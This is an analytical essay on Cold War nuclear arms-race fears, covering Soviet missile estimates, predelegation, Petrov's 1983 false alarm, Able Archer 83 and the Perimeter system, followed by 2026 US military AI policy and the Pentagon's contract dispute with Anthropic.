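The number of Soviet ICBM launchers then rose fast, from 91 in mid-1963 to 1,527 in October 1972, or about 155 a year. The 1972 figure comes from a declassified American estimate posted by The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents. The estimate also lists 516 launchers for submarine missiles. Some of this growth was probably a response to the American build-up. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of the estimates, describes a Soviet leadership willing to make great sacrifices to match or exceed American deployments. But Soviet engineers had begun urgent work on the second generation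 of missiles in about 1958, before the United States had any ICBMs in service.

### McNamara's account and Wohlstetter's reply

By 1967 McNamara had changed his mind about building more missiles. In June he tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. On 18 September McNamara told American editors and publishers that each side shaped the other's plans. A build-up by either, or even a realistic possibility of one, triggered a response, "Whatever be their intentions, whatever be our intentions". He called this the action-reaction phenomenon. Canada Declassified's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* summarises his example of a heavy American missile defence. The Soviet Union would add enough missiles to overwhelm it, and both countries would have spent a great deal for nothing.

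McNamara's account was meant to hold whatever the rival wanted, whereas the spiral model depends on the rival being frightened. Even an aggressor would build more missiles if a new defence threatened to make its existing ones useless.

His own speech contained a competing explanation. He described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, by which any system that worked created pressure to buy far more of it than prudence required. That pressure comes from inside a country and can arise without any action by a rival. Most of his speech argued against the arms race, but he then announced a limited missile defence aimed at China.

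Wohlstetter answered in 1974, and Krepon reports that he called the action-reaction syndrome a "portentous tautology", a grand-sounding statement that is true by definition. The criticism has some merit, because if any Soviet purchase counts as a reaction, however large or late, no evidence could count against the theory.

Wohlstetter also argued that American agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet strength, and this objection is harder to answer. If the United States was buying weapons because it exaggerated the Soviet threat, its estimates should have been too high. They were far too high until 1961, but according to the CIA history, forecasts in the 1960s tended to underestimate Soviet forces. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11-4-63* (1963), for example, U.S. intelligence analysts saw no evidence that Moscow was trying even to match American numbers of intercontinental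 weapons. By 1972, the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States had Minutemen in 1967.

A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that the reverse was true, because the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the official "worst case". The two sides were partly using different forecasts. Official estimates gave both an expected course of events and a worse one that was merely possible, and Soviet forces could exceed the first while staying below the second. The critic attributed the arms race to pessimistic officials who treated the worst case as the probable one. McNamara's advice to Kennedy fits that description, since he wanted to double the requirement whatever the estimate was. American overbuilding could therefore continue even in years when the forecasts were too low.

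Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter, made the best-known objection to McNamara's account. His successor, Caspar Weinberger, quoted him to the Senate in January 1981: "When we build they build. When we stop they build." The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records the testimony, and Krepon gives a slightly different wording. Brown supported arms control, so he was not simply arguing for more weapons.

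His remark is partly unfair, because the United States never quite stopped. It put several warheads on many of its missiles, and by the mid-1970s its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, as Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The Soviet Union did not deploy a missile with several warheads until 1974. Although the Americans had stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a Soviet general could point out that each new model was more dangerous than the last.

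Even if the United States had stopped building missiles, a rival that was behind might have kept building until it caught up, reacting to the missiles America already had rather than to its latest purchase. This explains much of the Soviet growth of the 1960s without assuming a wish to dominate. But a Soviet leadership that wanted superiority would have behaved in the same way until it drew level, so the numbers alone do not show which motive it had. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) accepted Wohlstetter's view that the phrase "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but observed that each country was almost desperately attentive to the details of the other's arms programmes.

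The evidence counts most against a simple spiral in which each side promptly responds to the other's last move and relaxes when the other does. American leaders did not relax in 1961, when they had excellent evidence that the Soviet force was tiny, and Soviet leaders did not relax when American launcher numbers levelled off. Fear mattered to both sides, but American leaders responded to it by building forces as insurance against any possible rival, so photographs of the actual Soviet force could do little to reassure them.

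### What counting could settle

The United States continued to overestimate Soviet missile forces after it had satellites. In the 1970s some intelligence analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles on the ground. By then the dispute had moved from the number of launchers to the quality of the missiles, which is much harder to judge by satellite. Podvig writes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do and that the window never existed.

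The false 1957 forecast of Soviet missile numbers lasted less than four years and collapsed thirteen months after the first successful reconnaissance satellite flight. Anyone who believed in hundreds of hidden missiles had to say where they were, and analysts could then check satellite photographs of the place for launchers. No photograph could have settled Soviet suspicions about American germ research in the same way.

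## Fear of a first strike and the automation of nuclear launch

Officials in Washington and Moscow could count each other's missile launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs could not show whether anyone meant to fire first. Each side feared that the other might be ruthless enough to start a war by killing the few people who could order a reply, or by cutting them off from their forces. Both governments therefore prepared to let someone lower down give the order. The United States gave a handful of generals and admirals permission in advance. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system of sensors and rockets carrying radio transmitters, with a small crew in a bunker.

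### Eisenhower's advance authority

Historians call the American arrangement predelegation. Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) traces it to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. On 22 May 1957 he approved wider guidelines for emergencies, such as a nuclear attack on the United States while nobody could reach him. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved the instructions in late 1959 so that top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, could respond rapidly.

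The instructions covered a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an attack on a major American force, a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States. Apart from the mention of missiles, they did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If the armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Fear of a sudden attack on the president does not fully explain that permission. It also suited the plans of American and NATO planners in the 1950s, who expected to use nuclear weapons early in any large war in central Europe.

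Eisenhower knew he was taking a risk. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He repeatedly tightened the wording so that no officer could assume the authority by accident or on false information. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or his successor. One set of instructions, reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also required the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

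He judged that Soviet leaders were not reckless enough to make a decision that would destroy their own country, and Burr thinks this judgment let him tolerate the risks of predelegation. The case for predelegation required only an enemy that might attack without warning if it expected to escape retaliation.

The instructions were kept secret for a different reason. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would learn of them and might restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them. The public learned of the instructions in the early 1980s, but the Defense Department did not agree to release details for nearly two more decades.

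### What Soviet agents looked for

Soviet commanders had their own reasons to expect a surprise attack. Many had lived through the German invasion of June 1941 as young men. The US nuclear war plan would also have alarmed them, since it consistently included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Soviet leaders kept a similar option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

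Around the end of the Cold War, a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officials, and almost all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Some had studied photographs of American missile silos, which stood close together and looked poorly protected, and concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for firing first. Satellite photography had corrected American errors about Soviet missile numbers, but it gave Soviet officers another reason to suspect American intentions.

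In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers about RYaN, an operation to detect a coming attack, in speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018). The name comes from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a telegram listing warning signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, smuggled it out of the embassy in his pocket, according to CrimeReads.

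Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses East German and Soviet files to describe the signs agents were to watch for. These included unusually full car parks at government offices, secretaries arriving at odd hours, and officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls. Agents were also to look for blood drives, checks on fallout shelters, museums closing to evacuate their collections, transfers of large sums to Swiss banks, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* reports that the list had 292 entries by the mid-1980s.

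Many of the 292 signs also occur in peacetime. If each had only a one in twenty chance of appearing in a quiet month, about fifteen would appear anyway. The reporting rules made this worse, because KGB stations abroad had to pass on alarming information even when their own officers doubted it, while nobody had a matching duty to report reassuring information. Such a system can raise a government's estimate of the danger but is very unlikely to lower it. The Nuclear Museum quotes Gordievsky as later saying that the London end of the operation sometimes resembled the Marx Brothers.

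Miles argues that historians have overstated RYaN's importance. He found that the KGB ran it as a research project on the use of computers in intelligence, and that the people involved were still arguing about which signs to include. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who headed the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the Stasi, the East German secret police, that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's head of foreign intelligence, thought RYaN was a waste of time. Miles shows convincingly that the computer system was unfinished, but KGB stations could still have sent alarming telegrams without it.

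Andropov was less alarmed in private than his operation suggests. In July 1981 he told the Stasi's chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way without fighting.

### An airliner and a false alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the Soviet side had been certain the aircraft was on a reconnaissance mission. The people who made that mistake had time to look at the aircraft, but they expected hostility, which made the innocent explanation hard to see.

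Less than four weeks later, shortly after midnight on 26 September, a computer reported that American missiles were on their way. There were five, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes what followed. The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures showed no launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

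Stanislav Petrov judged the 1983 alarm false because he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in such a tense year, knew that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and distrusted a system that had entered service only the previous December. A commission later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. According to Podvig, the Soviet early-warning system was rather unreliable and its operators knew it. Deploying it in that state was close to reckless by Soviet standards, and the operators' doubts served as the safeguard.

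Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated" in popular accounts, which say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Three higher command centres, the last of them the General Staff's, stood between Petrov's bunker and any decision. Even if all three had believed the alarm, the country's leaders would at most have sent what Podvig calls the preliminary command. This command made Soviet missiles and their control systems able to carry out a launch order, which they physically could not do in peacetime. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch.

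The Soviet military had adopted this procedure partly because it had no radars stationed near the United States, so a warning would have come too late for a considered decision. Its planners aimed to absorb an attack and then retaliate. They judged that even if only about 15 percent of their mobile launchers survived, these could destroy 80 targets.

Other false alarms ended in the same way. In January 1978 an officer showing a Far Eastern radar station to a visiting party official ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the General Staff received warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and officers at all but one recognised the error and ignored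 the order. These officers could disregard a machine because they had some idea of what a real crisis would look like.

### Able Archer 83

NATO held its annual rehearsal for releasing nuclear weapons, called Able Archer 83, from 7 to 11 November 1983. In the script, as described in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021), fighting between the superpowers' allies in the Middle East drew in the superpowers, and the Soviet Union took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet forces then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and finally an all-out attack. Reagan and other senior American officials stayed out of the 1983 exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

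During NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise, some Soviet forces raised their readiness. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw this and advised against raising American readiness in response. He later became convinced that war had been very close, and when he retired in 1989 he pressed for a new investigation. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which is independent of the intelligence agencies, finished its report in February 1990. The National Security Archive (2015) published it after a twelve-year effort to get it released.

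The board concluded that American actions might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It found that important Soviet leaders genuinely believed the United States was seeking a decisive superiority that might lead it to attack. It relied on Gordievsky, on the Soviet alert, and on RYaN, which it thought had fed Soviet fears in a self-reinforcing cycle. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists other measures from the report, including a suspension of air traffic in the Soviet Union during the exercise. The board was more cautious about the exercise itself, writing that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned that it hid a real attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

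After the State Department released more documents in February 2021, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2021) went further, writing that the United States and the Soviet Union had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

Miles denies that Soviet leaders ever thought of striking first. He read East German and Czechoslovak officers' reports on Able Archer. The officers knew the script in advance, described Able Archer as an exercise without troops, and recorded that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. The Stasi's spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A Soviet general later said that his side listened every hour to the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed it would recognise a real order. On 15 November the Politburo met and discussed only domestic business, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the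 airliner was shot down.

Miles also traces most accounts of the near miss back to Gordievsky, who was in London and said he had seen urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November. Nobody has found these telegrams in an archive. Gordievsky later said that the exercise was not a cause of urgent concern.

The two sides rely partly on different evidence. The board had mostly Western evidence about what Soviet officials feared. Miles had Eastern European papers written at the time, but the KGB's archives are closed, and reports by East German officers cannot show what Andropov, Soviet leader since November 1982, was thinking on his sickbed. Retired Soviet generals had a reason to deny that they had panicked, but a shared cover story seems unlikely because so many of them, in such different posts, gave the same account.

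One of Miles's best arguments is that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, whereas a frightened army would have stayed ready. But according to The Week's summary of the board's report, the alert ended with the exercise, two days later, and Miles himself elsewhere says the simulated nuclear use ran from 7 to 11 November. These conflicts weaken the argument, at least until someone establishes when the alert ended and when the simulated nuclear use began.

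There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American superiority and an accidental war. In June 1983 Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about war through miscalculation, and Harriman thought the worry was real, according to the National Security Archive. There is only weak evidence that Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer for an attack or came close to launching. American intelligence agencies were probably right to judge in 1984 that Moscow did not expect an imminent war. A later CIA study (1997) adds that the Kremlin used the war scare for its own purposes at home, so public Soviet alarm is a poor measure of private alarm.

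None of this shows that the autumn of 1983 was safe. Viktor Surikov, one of the interviewed Soviet specialists, insisted in 1993 that the basic Soviet plan had been to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Podvig's account suggests that he was wrong, but if he was right, a real crisis would have been far more dangerous than a false alarm or a rehearsal.

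A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. He added that he could not see what they had that anyone would want. Acheson had also found American intentions obviously peaceful in 1949, but Reagan, unlike him, concluded that the other side needed reassurance.

### How Perimeter worked

Leaders who plan to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded on their territory must worry that no one will be left alive to give the order. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders were old and ill, and the United States was about to place fast Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The commander of Soviet missile defences called them a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate if its leaders were killed. Outsiders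 may not know exactly how it worked.

| Step | Who or what acted |
|---|---|
| In a crisis, a preliminary command authorises a reserve command post to act | The country's leaders |
| Sensors register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Machines |
| The post tries to reach the leadership and the General Staff and gets no answer | Machines |
| Someone decides whether to send the launch order | The crew of the post |
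| Command rockets take off and broadcast the order in flight | Machines |
| Missiles across the country launch without their local crews | Machines |

If the second or third condition failed, nothing happened. An expert explained on American public radio (KPBS, 2009) that the system shut itself off if it could still communicate with the defence ministry, since that indicated people were alive.

The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair first described the system to the public. His *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and run it, and American officials confirmed key details. Blair reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984. From a mock war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station then transmitted a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar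 test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a large missile in a silo there. That missile launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to Kamchatka on the Pacific coast.

Sources disagree about the fourth step. Blair wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic, which leaves the crew little to decide. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had, but someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch. The public radio account goes further and gives a junior officer in the bunker the power to launch.

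Even a crew with full discretion would have been in a worse position than Petrov. He had a second source to check, superiors to telephone and a good idea of what an American attack would look like. A crew in a sealed bunker, with its communication lines dead and its instruments showing explosions, would have had almost no reason except its own doubts to distrust the machine, so human control might have meant little more than a chance to hesitate.

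### The version that Soviet officers refused

Surikov told his interviewer that he and his staff had designed a trigger that needed no crew. Sensors for shock, light and radiation would launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or could not communicate. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), the published record of the interviews, he says that his institute's director and the party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, evidently after Akhromeev became Chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design.

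General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's adviser on nuclear doctrine, said that the Soviet military had explored automatic triggers but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable". Several other interviewees told the researchers that an automatic trigger existed and that officers would switch it on only in a crisis. Podvig agrees with Danilevich and concludes that the system never operated automatically. Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but that the idea lacked support among the leadership. The 1984 test does not show which account is right, because the same radio station and rockets would have worked equally well whether a crew or a sensor triggered the launch.

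If Akhromeev did reject the automatic trigger, he did so while leading a military whose senior officers consistently feared an American first strike. He did not need to think better of the Americans to reject it, because the objections Danilevich reported concerned the Soviet Union's own system, which could have failed whatever the Americans intended. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

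### Whether a secret system could calm anyone

Two Russian specialists, Valery Yarynich and his colleague Zheleznyakov, have argued that Perimeter made war less likely. Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their account from *Wired*. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning and fears he will soon be dead is under pressure to fire at once. If he knows retaliation will follow his death, he can switch on the system and wait. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", meaning those on the Soviet side.

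Assured retaliation reduces what a leader in the earlier game loses by holding back when the rival strikes. If that loss falls from 7 to 1, the probability of a rival strike at which he should fire rises from one in eight to one in two, so he can hold back even after a much more alarming report.

This works only for leaders who would fire early for fear of losing their chance to retaliate. A leader might also fire early to destroy enemy missiles before they launch and save some of his own people, and Perimeter did nothing to reduce that motive. The argument also depends on how nervous Soviet leaders were to begin with. If Podvig is right that they already planned to wait for explosions, Perimeter mainly made that plan workable. If Surikov is right that they distrusted their ability to survive an attack, it eased a dangerous pressure to fire early.

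In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent war because nobody has announced it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) took its title from the film. The real Soviet system had the same weakness as a deterrent to American attack, because a secret system could not change the mind of a planner in Washington who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Eisenhower's instructions were also secret, so a Soviet planner could not know that American generals might retaliate without a president. Secrecy matters less if the Soviet system existed to restrain Soviet leaders, who needed only to know about it themselves.

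The officials who wanted a fully automatic mode proposed to notify the adversary when they switched it on. Their design was riskier, but it would have been the better deterrent if the adversary believed the notice. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but the promise met with considerable scepticism. According to Podvig, Soviet forces at the time had neither the ability nor a plan to launch a first strike on American strategic forces. The Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that its launch procedures required it to wait for explosions.

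A system that can launch after the leadership falls silent could also launch by mistake, and announcing the system would not remove that danger. RAND lists the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three paths to an accidental nuclear war. Blair thought the risk of a mistaken launch was impossible to measure but clearly higher in a crisis, when leaders would be most likely to activate the system. By that reasoning, an accident was most likely when each side already thought the worst of the other. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the November 1984 test, and the launches seemed unremarkable.

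## American statements about China's restraint, and American policy

Lewis Strauss made his argument about a "government of atheists" in a letter that the public could not read, but President Donald Trump made a similar charge openly in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security and which he signed on 5 June. Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed the military's adoption of AI with needless bureaucracy while America's competitors had been using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

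Trump named no competitor and cited no incident, weapon or document. He probably had China in mind above all, since *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes his administration's July 2025 AI plan as aimed at winning a race, primarily against China.

### What American politicians and officials say about rivals

Trump's charge is closest to the fear of being outpaced, because he set it beside a complaint about American slowness. But he did not claim that competitors had moved faster because they neglected oversight, and without that claim their ethics are no reason for the United States to hurry. He also did not describe what they would do with an advantage, so he did not express the fear of the rival's victory. Nor did he express the fear of cheating, since he was not discussing an agreement.

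In the next paragraph Trump called American forces "the most effective and moral military" in history. Acheson had been just as sure of American good faith in 1949. Trump's reason was that American commanders answer through a chain of command to elected civilians. That is a real difference between the two countries, but a Chinese officer cannot tell from it whether a particular American drone needs a person's approval before it fires.

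Trump also ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, including how other governments use it and what rules they apply. This could supply the evidence he left out, though the agencies may already hold some in secret. But the order covers foreign uses and policies "that pose a threat" to the United States, so an analyst who took it literally might never look for a Chinese regulation requiring an officer to approve every strike. Such a regulation would matter to American planners as much as the lack of one. The KGB's search for signs of an American attack had a similar bias towards alarming news.

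Another argument does not depend on the rival's ethics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, senior defence officials have stated that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to do so. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. This fear of being outpaced would apply just as well to a scrupulous rival that had tested its weapons for years.

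The officials' claim is at least conditional, whereas Truman in 1950 asked only whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. A government in the assurance game would make a similar promise to hold back as long as the other side did. But the officials have not confirmed whether the United States is already developing these weapons, so a Chinese planner cannot tell whether they think China has already met the condition.

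Members of Congress have drawn opposite conclusions from the danger of unscrupulous adversaries. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news site NOTUS, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argues that any policy on autonomous weapons must account for what adversaries are doing, because American forces need to be able to respond to their new capabilities. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, urged caution in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He argued that American forces depend on foreign bases, and that a host government might expel them if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in its country. He added that an adversary could cause this deliberately by manipulating a system the Americans had fielded in haste.

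Gallego had no evidence that any government plans to do this, and he asked the department whether it had studied the possibility. Still, he identified a weakness in the argument that an unscrupulous rival is a reason to hurry, since such a rival is also the most likely to feed false signals to a badly tested machine.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

To judge whether American deployment is reckless by American standards, one has to know the standards. The main ones are in Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012. The 2023 version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.)

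Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must establish with sufficient confidence that the weapon works against an enemy trying to defeat it and finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further instructions from a person. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

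This policy does not ban autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, though some news reports have described it as a ban. It also does not require a person to approve each strike. "Human judgment" refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a 2018 American government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

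For the most autonomous weapons the directive adds a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group of three must approve it again before anyone fields it. Many weapons are exempt:

| Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that chooses and attacks its own targets once launched | Yes, twice |
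| An approved autonomous weapon with substantially different software, targets or surroundings | Yes, twice more |
| A missile that steers itself to a target a person has selected | No |
| A gun that shoots down incoming missiles at a base or ship while an operator supervises | No |
| A supervised system that protects deployed drones by attacking enemy equipment | No |
| An autonomous jammer that disables equipment without lethal force | No |
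| A cyber weapon | The directive does not apply |

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". DefenseScoop (2023) reported that in March 2019, more than six years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or the exemptions had covered every proposal.

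In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which contains an approval procedure for weapons that need no operator once activated. The official may have been describing what American forces actually do. If so, their practice is stricter than the directive requires, and a future commander could relax it without breaking any rule. The directive is public, and Chinese officers who read it have reason to rely on its text over the official's assurance.

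The directive also barely covers software that recommends targets to a person, because it exempts systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. American forces already use AI to find likely targets. Early in the war in Iran, they mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, and NOTUS reports that the likely cause was outdated data. A person approving that strike from the same data could easily have made the same mistake.

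Directive 3000.09 is a weaker commitment than a law, because the next defence secretary can rewrite it. But Congress requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reason, to notify Congress of any waiver, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements help American legislators more than they reassure Beijing, since reports to the committees need not be public.

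Even officials who intend to follow the rules may find that doing so slows them down. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that forces have good reason to retrain AI models on fresh battlefield data, but testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one. Testers cannot safely rely on old results, because a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside AI companies to review models during development. If that worked, a careful state would lose less time, and the fear of being outpaced would weaken.

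### "Speed wins"

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders. He described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins". He ordered officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables", and told the department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth tied funding and careers to these statements. Seven showcase projects must report every month on how quickly they deploy. They range from Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, to a service that gives three million staff access to commercial models. Each system's future funding will depend largely on data about how much people use it and how it affects missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest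 models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth did not ask for a separate count of how often the systems fail, though a careful official could include failures in the data on missions.

Much of this concerns office software, where a bad model wastes people's time, but other parts come closer to the use of force. One project covers AI agents to help commanders with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. He may have meant that testing should go faster, but the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he saw testing as an obstacle. A new Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. That could include Directive 3000.09, although the directive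 has its own waiver procedure and Hegseth did not mention it.

The phrase "imperfect alignment" has two possible meanings. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend, and in that sense Hegseth was accepting AI weapons and advisers that do not quite do what they should. Officials also use the word to mean agreement among offices, as Hegseth did elsewhere in the memorandum when he described his orders as "aligned with" a White House plan and demanded guidance that "aligns with" his directives. On that reading, he was making an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy and telling staff to act before every office had agreed. But some of those offices test weapons, so acting without their agreement could still lead to reckless deployment.

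China's ethics play no part in Hegseth's argument. He never mentioned China, and he did not discuss whether adversaries test their weapons or keep people in control. He described adversaries as opponents whom the United States already leads and must stay ahead of. He wrote that the race was "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, and he worried that companies release better models every few months while the department works with old ones.

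The strategy would therefore read the same if American intelligence learned that the Chinese army tests its AI systems thoroughly. Hegseth offered no condition under which the department would slow down, whereas a government in the assurance game would slow down once it had good evidence of its rival's restraint. His instructions look more like those of a state that gains by rushing whatever its rival does. This inference has limits, because the strategy's classified annexes may contain more about China, and a secretary giving orders doesn't have to list all his reasons.

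Hegseth's claim to be ahead also weakens his conclusion, because a state with a lead can use some of its lead time for testing. He could answer that a lead in AI lasts only months, as his 30-day rule suggests he believes, but then whatever the department gains by skipping a few months of tests will also vanish quickly.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy soon brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, which ruled out such restrictions.

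*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out the sequence, drawing on a court's account. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials said they might use government powers to make Anthropic hand over the technology if Amodei refused, and might also bar it from future defence work. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

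The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on social media that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. He wanted access for all lawful purposes, and said that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical military operations and put troops at risk.

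Amodei replied that the department's final wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use, according to Fortune (2026). He objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because he considered the most advanced AI systems "not reliable enough" to power them, according to another Fortune (2026) report. He did not oppose military AI as such, and Claude was already running on the government's classified networks. It reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran.

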